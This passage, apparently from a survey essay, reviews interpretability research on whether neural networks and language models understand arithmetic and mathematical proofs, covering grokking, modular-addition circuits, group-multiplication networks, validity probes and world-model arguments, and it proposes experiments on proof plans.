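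Testing on unfamiliar theorems helps rule out recall of memorized proofs. A model has probably seen many proofs that n² + n is even, and n² + 3n is very similar. It is less likely to have seen a proof that n² + 15n + 26 is always even, which follows from the factors n + 2 and n + 13, or that n(n + 4)(n + 8) is always a multiple of 3. Researchers should find the relevant directions with one set of theorems, then use them unchanged on the new set. If the swaps work only on the theorems that supplied the directions, that is evidence against the model having a general grasp of the argument.

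Finally, we should test the model on valid proofs with pointless steps. We could add this sentence to the factor proof: "Adding 6 to n² + 3n and subtracting it again gives n² + 3n." It is true, so a checker would accept it, but it serves no goal. A model that follows the plan should represent the sentence as valid without connecting it to any subgoal, and removing the sentence's effect on the activations should leave the model's representation of the rest of the argument intact.

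A reader who understands both proofs can tell the useless step from the useful one, although both are valid. In the expansion proof about sums of two squares, subtracting 2abcd and adding it back looks just as strange as the useless step, but the proof needs it to form the two squares. The model should therefore not learn that adding and subtracting the same thing is always pointless.

A misprint allows the opposite test. If the factor proof contains n(n + 2) where it should have n(n + 3), the step is wrong, but the plan is still recognizable. If a model understands the proof, its activations should represent both the error and the plan. If its activations distinguish valid steps from invalid ones in all these texts but never distinguish useful steps from pointless ones, the model is probably checking the proofs without understanding them.

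## Do networks that calculate correctly use a mathematical principle?

Researchers know the most about networks whose task is much simpler than reading a proof. They have trained small networks to do one kind of calculation and worked out in detail how some of them get their answers. Beckmann and Queloz think one of these networks has grasped a principle, so it is a good case for asking what grasping a principle requires.

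### Adding by turning

Modular addition wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Eight o'clock plus six hours is two o'clock, because 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol and was given no rule for adding them.

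Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by rotation. With 12 numbers instead of 113, the method would handle 8 + 6 like this:

1. Turn each number into an angle, at 30° per unit. This gives 240° for 8 and 180° for 6. Store each angle as its cosine and sine, which are (−0.5, −0.87) and (−1, 0).
2. Combine the two angles x and y with the formulas

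   cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

   sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

The result is (0.5, 0.87), the cosine and sine of 60°.
3. Score every possible answer c by the cosine of 60° − 30°c. The highest score is 1, for c = 2.

The wrapping needs no separate step, because 240° + 180° = 420°, which is the same position on the circle as 60°. The formulas in the second step are also the rule for multiplying complex numbers, which the norm proof about sums of two squares uses.

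One circle doesn't separate the answers very well, since 1 and 3 both score 0.87. Adding scores from several circles that turn at different speeds separates them better. On a second circle with 150° per unit, 2 still scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. The total for 2 is now 2, and no other answer totals more than 1. The network that Nanda and colleagues analyzed used five circles.

They checked this description by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five circles from the outputs increased the error considerably, while keeping only the five circles reduced the error by 70%. They also found ten directions in the activations, a cosine and a sine for each circle. When they removed these directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. This is strong evidence that the network uses the circles.

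### Why the jump comes late

The network soon got all its training sums right but failed on most new ones. Then, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose quickly to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking". Beckmann and Queloz say it invites comparison with a eureka moment.

Measurements by Nanda and colleagues during training suggest that the network changed gradually inside. At many points they removed the five circles from the outputs and measured the error on the training sums. This should hardly affect a network that has only memorized those sums, and it had little effect for the first 1,400 passes. From then until about pass 9,400, removing the circles increased the error more and more, although accuracy on new sums stayed low. The network was already building the rotation circuit and using it for sums it had also memorized.

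The network still got new sums wrong because the memorized material interfered with the general method, an effect *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) describes as noise. Training also included weight decay, a penalty that pushes all weights towards zero. The rotation circuit can produce the same answers as the memorized table with smaller weights, so the penalty gradually removed the table. Most of this removal happened between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when accuracy on new sums jumped. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, accuracy on new sums never jumped. With enough training sums, it rose without a delay.

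An observer who saw only the answers to new sums would have dated the change thousands of passes too late. The sudden jump is weak evidence that the network had an insight.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that other networks seemed to add in a different way. They called the rotation method the clock and the new one the pizza. Both place the numbers on a circle, but the pizza method takes the midpoint of the two positions instead of adding the angles. Here are four sums that all equal 2 modulo 12:

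| Sum | Direction of the midpoint from the center | Distance from the center |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | towards 1 | 1 |
| 8 + 6 | towards 7 | 0.87 |
| 3 + 11 | towards 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 + 10 | none | 0 |

The midpoints all lie on the line through 1 and 7, and each possible answer has its own line. The network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint, like finding the right slice of a pizza. This is easier for the network than the clock method, which requires multiplying one input by the other. The weakness is that opposite numbers have their midpoint at the center, where all the lines meet. For 5 and 11, for example, the midpoint doesn't identify the answer, which is 4 modulo 12.

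Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the methods apart. In a network that uses the pizza method, the score of the correct answer should depend on how far apart the two numbers are. It did in one of their networks but mostly didn't in another. When they reduced the first network to one circle, it got 32.8% of sums right, but with three circles it got 91.4%, because numbers nearly opposite on one circle need not be on another. Many networks used neither method. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only about 34% arranged the numbers in clear circles.

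In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that there were two methods. They downloaded the two published networks, sorted their neurons by circle, and studied each group as a whole. In both networks, more than 99% of the variation in a typical group lay in a flat disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. The supposed clock network was also most active when the two numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had used to identify the pizza method. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that the clock method can't arise if the neurons meet certain conditions, and they report that the networks they trained almost always meet them.

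If they are right, networks of this kind could use the clock method but don't learn it in practice. Most of what Nanda and colleagues found still seems to hold, including the circles, the damage to performance from removing them, and the later activations that follow the sum of the angles. But the explanation of how the network gets from two positions to their sum would change. The claim that the network uses the angle-addition formulas is therefore less secure than the claim that it treats the numbers as positions on a circle.

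Researchers can also miss a principle by looking for the wrong one. Networks that learned modular multiplication seemed to use every possible circle at once, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that the mess came from the analysis. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
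|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value modulo 7 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Modulo 7, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so adding the exponents gives their product as 3⁵, which is 5. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When the researchers arranged the numbers by exponent instead of by size, a few clear circles appeared, and the network turned out to be adding exponents. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) also found circles in a quite different kind of model, an image generator trained to add numbers shown as pictures, which combined repeating features using trigonometric formulas.

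### Two explanations of one network

Modular addition is an example of a group, the kind of structure in McKay's proof. A harder example is the group of permutations of five objects, which are the 120 ways to rearrange them. Multiplying two permutations means carrying out one after the other. Small networks can learn this multiplication table too, and two teams gave different explanations of how they do it.

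*A Toy Model of Universality* proposed that networks use representations. A representation assigns a matrix (a grid of numbers) to each permutation, so that multiplying the matrices of two permutations gives the matrix of their product. The simplest useful one assigns 1 to every even permutation, meaning one that takes an even number of swaps, and −1 to every odd one. Two odd permutations in a row make an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. Larger matrices capture more about each permutation, and the matrix of the product identifies the answer.

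*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes something more like a set of simple questions in the same kind of network. One of these might be whether the product moves object 1 to position 5. It does exactly when the first permutation puts object 1 in the position that the second permutation moves to position 5. A neuron can check this by adding two numbers. The first is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on where the first permutation puts object 1. The second is the opposite of the number for the position that the second permutation moves to position 5. The sum is zero only if the two positions match. There are 25 such questions, one for each pair of object and position, and together their answers identify the product.

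*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found that the two earlier teams had each seen part of the same structure. The matrices in these networks rearrange a small set of points. For permutations of four objects, the points can be the corners of a tetrahedron, which the matrices rearrange just as the permutations rearrange the objects. A neuron that tracks where one corner goes gives the same value to every permutation that sends that corner to the same place, as Stander and colleagues observed. Its values also come from the entries of the matrices, as *A Toy Model of Universality* observed.

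The combined explanation also accounts for a difference that the earlier ones did not explain. Networks learn one representation of the permutations of five objects much more often than another, even though both use matrices of the same size. The one they learn more often needs a set of only 5 points, which takes at least 25 neurons, while the other needs 10 points and at least 100 neurons.

Stander and colleagues used interventions to support their explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated these on a network for which the explanation could not be correct, and the results still seemed to support it. So an intervention can have the predicted effect even when the explanation behind the prediction is wrong. Anyone who runs swaps on models that read proofs should check whether the swaps would also seem to confirm a description known to be false.

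### How much does an explanation capture?

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed grading an explanation more strictly, by using it to prove that the network is accurate. They trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with almost 17 million possible inputs. Running a network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this takes a very long time and requires no understanding of how the network works.

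A good explanation allows a shorter proof. These networks give about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and then copy the number that gets the most attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. A proof that uses these facts can check far fewer cases. But the real network never fits the explanation perfectly, so the proof has to assume that all the deviations combine in the worst possible way, and it therefore guarantees less.

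| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Separate the network into its parts and ignore order | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

A better explanation should improve the trade-off by allowing a shorter proof, a higher guarantee, or both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that this standard rewards simplicity as well as accuracy.

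Wu and colleagues used the method to compare explanations of 100 networks that multiply permutations of five objects. A proof based on the cancellation account of Stander and colleagues could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. A proof based on the moving points guaranteed accuracy of at least 50.4% on average and took about a third as long as trying every input. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. They found that many of the networks for which this proof failed did not fit the explanation, for example because they lacked some of the neurons it requires.

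A high guarantee is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a low one is weaker evidence against it because, as Wu and colleagues admit, someone might turn the cancellation account into a better proof. Long and compact proofs differ in much the same way as the two proofs about calculator numbers. But a compact proof measures how well the researchers understand the network. One could write an equally compact proof about a pocket calculator, so such a proof isn't evidence that the network itself understands anything.

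Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, tested their explanation by predicting, from the multiplication table alone, which part of the space of possible inputs a network would come to use. For permutations of five objects, this part has 16 of the 120 dimensions, and there are two equally good candidates. Ordinary networks took a median of 64,050 training steps to generalize, while networks confined to the right 16 dimensions from the start took 150.

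They also proved that a network given only whether each permutation was even or odd could never get more than 1 in 60 products right, however long it trained. Ordinary networks began with about 13% of their representation of the inputs in the predicted dimensions and ended with a median of about 90%. These results fit Nanda and colleagues' finding that the network makes steady progress while its accuracy on new cases stays flat. They also make it unlikely that researchers read the structure into the network afterwards, because the symmetry of the task determined the structure in advance.

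### How language models add

Language models learn to add as a by-product of predicting text, rather than by training on a separate addition or multiplication table. Beckmann and Queloz discuss several studies of how they do it. In 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark argued that language models use trigonometry, as the small networks do, while Nikankin and colleagues argued that they use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each work only in some cases.

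These descriptions conflict less than they seem to. Finding the last digit of a sum is addition modulo 10, which a model can do with a circle of ten positions, so the circles may be some of the heuristics. But unlike the small networks, language models apparently don't compute the whole answer with a single method.

Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 found that the model used several paths at once to add 36 and 59. One put the total at roughly 92. Another used the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the answer ends in 5, and a third worked out that it ends in 95. Together they led to 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying the 1.

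The model had probably learned this explanation from text about arithmetic, separately from learning to add. The mismatch shows that the model can have an explanation it doesn't use when calculating. It doesn't show that the model fails to understand addition, since many adults would also recite the school method after simply recalling that 6 + 9 is 15.

*Arithmetic Pedagogy for Language Models* (Lumbantobing and Situngkir, 2026) suggests that a model's training history affects which method it uses. It describes a small language model trained on arithmetic problems in Indonesian, solved step by step from left to right. The model first learned to follow the procedure, and later also began to retrieve intermediate results without working them out, much as people do in mental arithmetic. It solved over 80% of new problems.

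This is almost the reverse of grokking, where a general method replaces memorized answers. It also makes it harder to treat retrieval as a sign of poor understanding. A person who once worked out 7 × 8 by repeated addition and now remembers the answer doesn't understand multiplication any less. Their understanding depends on whether they could still work it out, which an experimenter would have to test separately.

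### Is this principled understanding?

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three tiers of machine understanding. A model has *conceptual understanding* if a feature connects many appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It has *state-of-the-world understanding* if it represents how things are related and, in the best cases, updates that representation as they change. Their main example of this second tier is Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read the contents of all 64 squares from its activations, and when they edited a square in the activations, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

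The highest tier is *principled understanding*, in which a model has a circuit for the rule that connects many facts. Beckmann and Queloz name two signs of it, which are handling new cases and compressing a large collection of examples into something smaller. The modular addition network shows both, since it gets nearly all of about 8,900 unfamiliar sums right with smaller weights than when it relied on memory. This looks like progress towards an explanation by Kitcher's standard of deriving many conclusions from few patterns.

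A slide rule shows both signs too, yet nobody thinks it understands logarithms. It can multiply numbers that nobody has tried on it before, and it replaces an enormous table. It multiplies two numbers by adding two lengths, which works because log(ab) = log a + log b. The network that multiplies modulo a prime by adding exponents works on nearly the same principle.

Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the inventor of the slide rule already knew about logarithms, while the network found its method from examples. That difference makes the result impressive, but finding a rule is not the same as seeing why it works. A child might notice, without help, that a number is a multiple of 9 whenever its digits add up to a multiple of 9. The rule handles new cases and replaces a long list. It works because 10, and therefore every power of 10, leaves remainder 1 when divided by 9, so a number and the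 sum of its digits leave the same remainder. A child who doesn't know this can't say whether the same test works for 3 (it does) or for 7 (it doesn't).

Hills would say that the child lacks control over the reason, and the modular addition network seems to lack it too. The network has one input for each number from 0 to 112, and its circles fit a modulus of 113. Someone who understood why rotation works could switch to a modulus of 59 at once by changing the size of the steps, but researchers have to train another network to add modulo 59. The network's success also depends on the angle formulas being true, or on some similar fact if Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right. No one has found anything inside the network that represents such a fact, let alone a reason for it.

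It is fair to object that this asks too much of a network that can't read or answer a general question, but that is a reason to make a more modest claim about the network. Beckmann and Queloz say only that its structure is "functionally analogous" to human understanding, and the experiments support a claim of about that strength. The network meets the first two of the five requirements for a test of proof understanding, because it encodes the structure that makes its answers correct and uses that structure. It partly meets the requirement to carry over to new cases, since it can do new sums but not new moduli. The other two requirements are about following a text, so they don't apply.

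Beckmann and Queloz point out that language models typically use parallel mechanisms, whereas philosophers have usually thought that deep understanding rests on few principles. They suggest that people need simplicity because they can't keep a thousand rules in mind, and that a model without this limit may understand things in its own way.

This is plausible for some kinds of understanding, but it fits badly with their own highest tier. If a model gets sums right by a thousand unrelated rules, no single circuit connects those sums. The model is then like someone who has divided each of the sixteen calculator numbers by 37 and still wonders whether the result is a coincidence. The example of 36 + 59 is not as bad as that, though. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, and this digit together with a good enough estimate determines the answer. A model could therefore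 use several small principles in parallel, and we would have to ask whether it grasps each one.

A language model, unlike the small networks, can answer questions about such a principle. Researchers could ask it whether every sum of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 ends in 5, and why. They could then disable the path that finds last digits and ask again. If the model now gets sums wrong but still answers the general question and gives the same explanation, its ability to explain the principle doesn't depend on the circuit that applies it. The circuit would then show how the model adds, but would be little evidence that it understands why the method works. If the model can no longer add correctly or explain the principle, but can still explain other things about numbers, the evidence that it understands the principle would be considerably stronger.

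## Do language models represent the structure of a multi-step argument?

The later steps of a proof depend on the earlier ones, whereas a network that adds modulo 113 does a single calculation. A model that reads or writes a proof might represent the validity of each step (whether it follows from what came before), the state of the argument (what it has established so far), or the plan (what each step is for). Checking a proof requires judging validity and keeping track of the state, but Poincaré's dissatisfied reader also wants the plan. Researchers have good evidence that models can track states in short artificial problems, weaker evidence about validity, and very little about plans.

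### Othello, trees and word problems

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues showed that they could read and edit the board state represented inside Othello-GPT, although they had never given the model the board or the rules. Gupta and Pruthi call this a landmark result for research on world models, by which they mean internal representations that track objects, their states and the rules for how those states change.

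The result depended on how researchers described the board. Li and colleagues needed nonlinear probes to tell black squares from white ones. Later that year, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes worked well when used to classify squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent.

A legal move in a game is like a valid step in a proof, and the board is like what the proof has established so far. Othello-GPT tracks the state of the board, but it probably has no plan, because the main version learned from games of random legal moves.

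Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, studied a task that has a goal. They trained a six-layer network to find paths through trees of 16 nodes, and it solved 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. A smaller tree might have these arrows:

7 → 3, 7 → 12, 3 → 9, 3 → 5, 12 → 4, 12 → 8.

Given the arrows, the start (7) and the goal (5), the network has to write the path 7, 3, 5. We can think of the arrows as permitted inferences, the start as an axiom and the goal as a theorem.

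The network works backwards from the goal, node 5. Its first layer copies the goal to the position where the network will write the next node. The second layer finds the arrow that ends at node 5 and adds node 3, where that arrow starts. The third layer finds the arrow that ends at node 3 and adds node 7, where that one starts. The path has already reached node 7, so the next node must be node 3.

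To test this description, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a layer's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant height above the goal. If the description is right, this swap should make no difference. For paths of up to five steps, the network performed nearly as well with the swap as without it. On longer paths, it worked backwards from several nodes at once, joined the resulting paths, and used a rule of thumb that favors nodes with more outgoing arrows.

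This is the closest thing to a plan in the early work, because the network starts from the goal and represents later steps before it writes earlier ones. But each node of a tree has only one arrow leading into it, so working backwards never requires a choice. A mathematician working backwards from a theorem can usually think of many statements that would imply it. Choosing among them is the part of a plan that Hamami and Morris's puzzled reader can't reproduce.

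Also in 2024, Tian Ye and colleagues reported hidden planning in a small model trained on artificial grade-school word problems. Before the model wrote the first line of a solution, they could use probes to identify which quantities the solution would need. This is relevant to the plan because it concerns what to calculate and what to leave out. However, the evidence came mainly from probes, and anyone can work out the needed quantities from the problem's text.

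### Do models work out intermediate results?

A model that solves a problem in several steps doesn't have to work out the intermediate results that a person would write down. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a GPT-2 model on chains of additions and subtractions modulo 23, such as

a = 4 + 6, d = a + 5, c = 1 + d.

The model had to give c immediately, without writing a or d. It solved all the problems with up to five steps, the longest it had trained on, as well as 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven.

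To test whether the model calculates d, Lin and colleagues changed the start of the chain to a = 4 + 1, d = a + 10. Now a is different, but d is still 15. Inserting activations from the changed problem affected the model during the first two steps and had much less effect from the third step onwards. When they changed the value of d too, the effect continued. We would expect this if the model calculates d and passes on only the result, so it is good evidence that the model tracks the state of the calculation. However, each equation used the result of the one before, so the task never required choosing what to do next.

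Lin and colleagues then trained a model on the same kind of problem with the equations in random order. This model solved only about 40% of five-step problems. Its mistakes depended heavily on how many equations subtracted a variable, as these results for five-step problems in forward order show:

| Equations that subtract a variable | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 92% | 20% | 4% | 5% | 3% |

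Their explanation is that the model adds up the numbers with the signs in front of them. For a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, this gives 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, which is right. But if b = 3 − a, the 6 and the 2 have to change sign, and the shortcut fails. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had the same weakness when it had to answer three-step problems immediately. Its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two of the equations subtracted a variable.

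The shortcut is sensible because the order of additions doesn't matter. A person who knew this would use it too, but would also know when to stop. The shortcut let the model avoid working out how the equations depend on each other, which is close to what Poincaré's reader wants to know about a proof. Models that write out their reasoning have less need for such shortcuts, so these results provide little evidence about how they find proofs.

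Even when a probe can read an intermediate result, the model may not be using it. Shalev Merin had Qwen2.5-7B name the capital of the country a given city is in. The model never wrote the country's name. At the last word of the prompt, a simple readout identified the country at least 92% of the time from layer 12 onwards. But replacing all the activations there with those from a prompt about another country, at any layer tested up to layer 20, didn't change the answer. The model was using the information about the country encoded at the city's name, earlier in the prompt. Replacing only the part of the activations there that encoded the country changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of pairs.

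Shalev Merin also tested whether the same model works out sub-answers in arithmetic before it answers. Take these two problems:

a = 1 + b, b = 3 + 2

a = 2 + b, b = 2 + 2

In both problems, a is 6. If the model works out b and carries it forward, then inserting the second problem's activations into the first, at the positions between the equation for b and the answer, should make the model calculate 1 + 4 = 5, which is the answer to neither problem. This happened in at most 0.3% of pairs, even though a probe at the end of the prompt could read b with up to 58% accuracy, compared with 20% for always guessing the most common value. Inserting activations at the digit that differed between the two equations for b gave the predicted answer in about 90% of pairs.

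So the model apparently went back to the original digits shortly before answering, instead of using a stored value of b. A similar test using pairs with different answers left open whether the model also carries a weak early trace of the final answer. Both tests used only problems the model had solved correctly, so a correct answer to a two-step problem is poor evidence that the model went through the state that a textbook solution would contain.

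### The order of work inside a model

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examines how models organize a short logical deduction. In a typical problem, A is true, B is false and C means "not A or not B", and the model has to determine whether C is true. The problems covered eleven rules of logic, and the harder ones required computing an intermediate truth value.

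Researchers replaced the activations for one part of the prompt with average values, one layer at a time. In all four models they studied, the facts mattered mainly in the early layers, the logical expression in the middle layers and the question in the late ones. This order stayed the same when the prompt gave the expression before the facts, so it seems to depend on the calculation and not just on the order of the text.

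Chen and colleagues also looked for the attention heads that do this. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another. Disabling 64 heads in Qwen3-14B that seemed to look up the facts cut the model's margin for the correct answer (its probability minus the wrong answer's) by an average of 0.74. Disabling 64 heads with no identified role raised the margin by 0.04.

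The results for the other model families are less convincing. In Mistral-7B, disabling heads without an identified role also did a lot of damage, and in Llama-3.1-8B the supposed roles were hard to separate. The analysis includes only pairs of problems in which the model answered both versions correctly. Llama and Mistral did so for about 35–40% of pairs, and guessing would do so for a quarter, so some of the correct answers may have been luck.

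On harder rules, the models kept relying on the original facts into the late layers, much as Qwen2.5-7B went back to the original digits. These results concern how models track the state of a deduction. Each problem specifies which expression to evaluate, so the model doesn't have to choose a strategy.

### Telling valid proofs from invalid ones

*Geometry of Reason* (Noël, 2026) claims that valid proofs produce a recognizable pattern in a model's attention, which determines how much each word draws on the others. Noël treats the words as points in a network, where more attention between two words makes a stronger link, and measures, roughly, how sharply the model's activations change between strongly linked words. In most of the models, the activations change less in valid proofs than in invalid ones.

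In seven models with up to 8 billion parameters, a single cutoff on one such measure separated valid from invalid Lean proofs with 86–96% accuracy. Choosing the measure and cutoff on separate data gave 83–86%. Always answering "invalid" would score about 57%.

The comparison has a serious flaw. People wrote the 154 proofs originally labeled valid and models wrote the 300 labeled invalid, so the pattern might reflect who wrote the proof. Noël tried to rule this out by comparing 16 sound and 16 faulty proofs, all written by models. One measure still separated the sound proofs from the faulty ones, but the others didn't. Noël also damaged 40 human proofs by deleting steps or substituting wrong lemmas, and the pattern changed clearly in the expected direction. That is better evidence, although a proof with a missing step may also just be more surprising text.

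Noël changed some of the labels too. When the method classified a proof as valid but Lean had rejected it, Noël reconsidered the label, and counted between 33 and 51 such proofs as valid for each model. Some of these changes are clearly right. For example, one proof correctly shows that 2003 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11, and Lean rejected it only because the check ran out of time. But in an audit of 51 such proofs, about 14% were unfinished attempts in which the model had admitted failure. Also, changing a label to match the method's answer can only raise the method's score.

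Models also tend to confuse validity with plausibility. "All fish can fly, and salmon are fish, so salmon can fly" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tested ten models on such arguments, using a measure on which 0 means plausibility has no effect. The models scored between 0.06 and 0.42 when they answered immediately, and between about −0.01 and 0.15 when they reasoned in writing. A probe for validity might therefore detect plausible conclusions instead. Researchers can check this by testing the probe on valid arguments with false conclusions and invalid arguments with true ones.

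Even a perfect detector of validity wouldn't show whether a model understands a proof. The expansion proof and the norm proof about sums of two squares are both valid, so the detector would give the same result for both.

### Pushing a model towards informal reasoning

Mathematicians often explain the purpose of a step in ordinary language, so models might represent plans where they process informal comments on a formal proof. Kirtania and Iyer collected about 7,400 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they included informal reasoning about a proof step. They subtracted the average activations for prompts without this reasoning from the average for prompts with it, which gave a direction associated with the presence of informal reasoning. They then added a multiple of this direction to the activations while the model wrote Lean proofs.

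The strongest of the three models proved 66.4% of 244 competition theorems with this adjustment and 48.2% without it. The other two gained less than four percentage points each, and on a harder set of 657 problems the best model solved seven instead of six. Random directions didn't produce the same improvement.

The adjustment affects how the model works, but it probably doesn't contain a plan. Kirtania and Iyer added the same direction for every theorem, and no single plan suits them all. The effect may be more like telling a student to think aloud. The gains were largest for proofs with fewer than five steps, where a plan should matter least. The model also sometimes found a correct proof even though its informal reasoning was wrong, so the plan it appears to write out need not guide the proof.

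*LeanProgress* (2025) trained a language model to predict the number of steps remaining in a proof from the goals that Lean displays at a given point, which is useful for proof search. Someone with a plan also has some idea of how much is left, but a probe for progress could succeed without detecting a plan, just by using what the current state looks like.

### What a record of states leaves out

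Gupta and Pruthi argue that tracking states, however accurately, isn't enough for understanding a proof. They claim that having a world model would not show that a language model understands proofs, but they don't claim that language models can't understand them. One of their examples is Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes.

Suppose a finite list contains every prime, and let N be the product of all the primes on the list, plus 1. Dividing N by any prime on the list leaves remainder 1, so none of them divides N. But N must have a prime factor, so the list was incomplete. For the list 2, 3, 5, for example, N is 31, a prime not on the list.

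A model that tracks the proof would represent the assumption, then N, then the fact that no prime on the list divides N, and then the contradiction. If someone asked why the theorem holds, the model could retrace these states in order. Gupta and Pruthi say this is only verification. Retracing the steps doesn't explain why anyone would consider N, so the steps would still seem to come from what Poincaré called caprice.

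The missing reason is the goal, which is to find a number that no prime on the list divides. Multiplying the primes and adding 1 is an easy way to get one. Knowing the goal also lets a reader see that subtracting 1 would usually work (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 = 29) and that adding 2 would not (2 × 3 × 5 + 2 = 32, which is divisible by 2). The list of states alone gives no particular reason to expect either result.

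Gupta and Pruthi also borrow a physics example from the philosopher Karl Popper. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that electrons jump between fixed orbits around an atom's nucleus. Someone could picture these jumps perfectly and still not understand the theory if they didn't know that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms give off light only at certain frequencies.

The argument seems right about Othello-GPT and about models that only track the values of variables. It applies less clearly to the network that finds paths through trees, because that network represents the goal and some of the nodes on the way to it before it writes the next step, and uses them to choose that step.

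### Could the plan be one more state?

Gupta and Pruthi anticipate the reply that a model could also represent "we need a number that no prime on the list divides" as a state, so that tracking states would include tracking the reasons for the steps. They summarize this reply as "world models can capture understanding if we put understanding into the states" and consider it circular, because "state" then covers whatever understanding turns out to require. They also object, as with the dominoes, that such claims become hard to refute.

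We can answer the second objection by naming a particular goal in advance and predicting what will happen if we change it. In Euclid's proof, we could change the goal from finding a new prime to finding a new prime that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. Adding 1 to the product then no longer works in general. The standard construction is to multiply the product of the listed primes of this form by 4 and subtract 1. For 3 and 7, this gives 4 × 21 − 1 = 83, which is a new prime of the right form.

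Suppose researchers identify activations that they think represent a model's goal in a proof. Before the model chooses N, they replace those activations with ones from a run that has a different goal but hasn't yet mentioned the construction for it. If the model then writes 4 × 21 − 1, that would be strong evidence that the activations represent the goal and guide the choice of N. If it still writes 21 + 1, the claim about those activations has failed.

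Such claims can fail in practice. Sion (2026) found this in *Before the Choice* when looking for something simpler than the motive for a proof step. The experiments tested whether a model that chooses one of several paths in a small artificial world also represents where an unchosen path leads. Sion distinguishes three claims that each need their own evidence: that the activations contain information about a possible future, that the model is actively working out that future, and that the information influences its choice.

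In the main test, which Sion had specified in advance, the probe scored 2%, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice scored 19.5%. A later experiment showed that a probe that can identify the path the model chose can sometimes work out the unchosen path by elimination. Sion then built pairs of worlds in which elimination couldn't work, and the probe was right 52.1% of the time, close to chance. Sion doesn't conclude that the model represents no alternatives, since the probe could have missed them.

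A probe that classifies proof steps by their purpose would need the same precautions. In Euclid's proof, a probe that responds to the phrase "add 1" could classify the purpose correctly every time without detecting any goal in the model. Researchers would need proofs in which the same step, such as adding and subtracting the same quantity, serves different purposes.

Independent tests therefore show that such claims can be refuted, but they don't fully answer the charge of circularity. If a model passes, we learn that it represents the proof's goals and uses them. We don't learn that understanding consists of tracking states, because our choice of goals as the states made the test relevant. Gupta and Pruthi can fairly say that the idea of a world model contributed little. But we don't need to settle whether the goal counts as a state to ask whether a model understands Euclid's proof.

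Changing the goal would also expose a model that only recites a reason, since a remembered explanation of why Euclid adds 1 doesn't help with primes that leave remainder 3.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare a model's activations on explanatory and non-explanatory proofs of the same theorem. Noël's study uses the closest materials, whole proofs, but it compares valid proofs with invalid ones. The studies with the best interventions use sums, trees and short deductions, which have no competing proofs to compare.

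*Explorable Proofs* (2026) links each written proof to a version in Lean so that human readers can try its steps on concrete examples and see which steps depend on which. In a laboratory study, an instructor preferred the descriptions of proofs written by participants who had used this tool to those written by participants who had used a chatbot. Researchers could ask a model for similar descriptions, but without the missing comparison they would have only its answers as evidence.

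## Can tests of a model's answers settle whether it understands?

A teacher finds out whether a student understands a proof by asking questions, without scanning the student's brain. One could argue that researchers should test models the same way. If understanding is a set of abilities, as Avigad holds, and it doesn't matter how a reader produces them, then a model that has those abilities understands, whatever its activations look like. Good enough tests would then settle the question without experiments on activations, though such experiments might show how the model understands.

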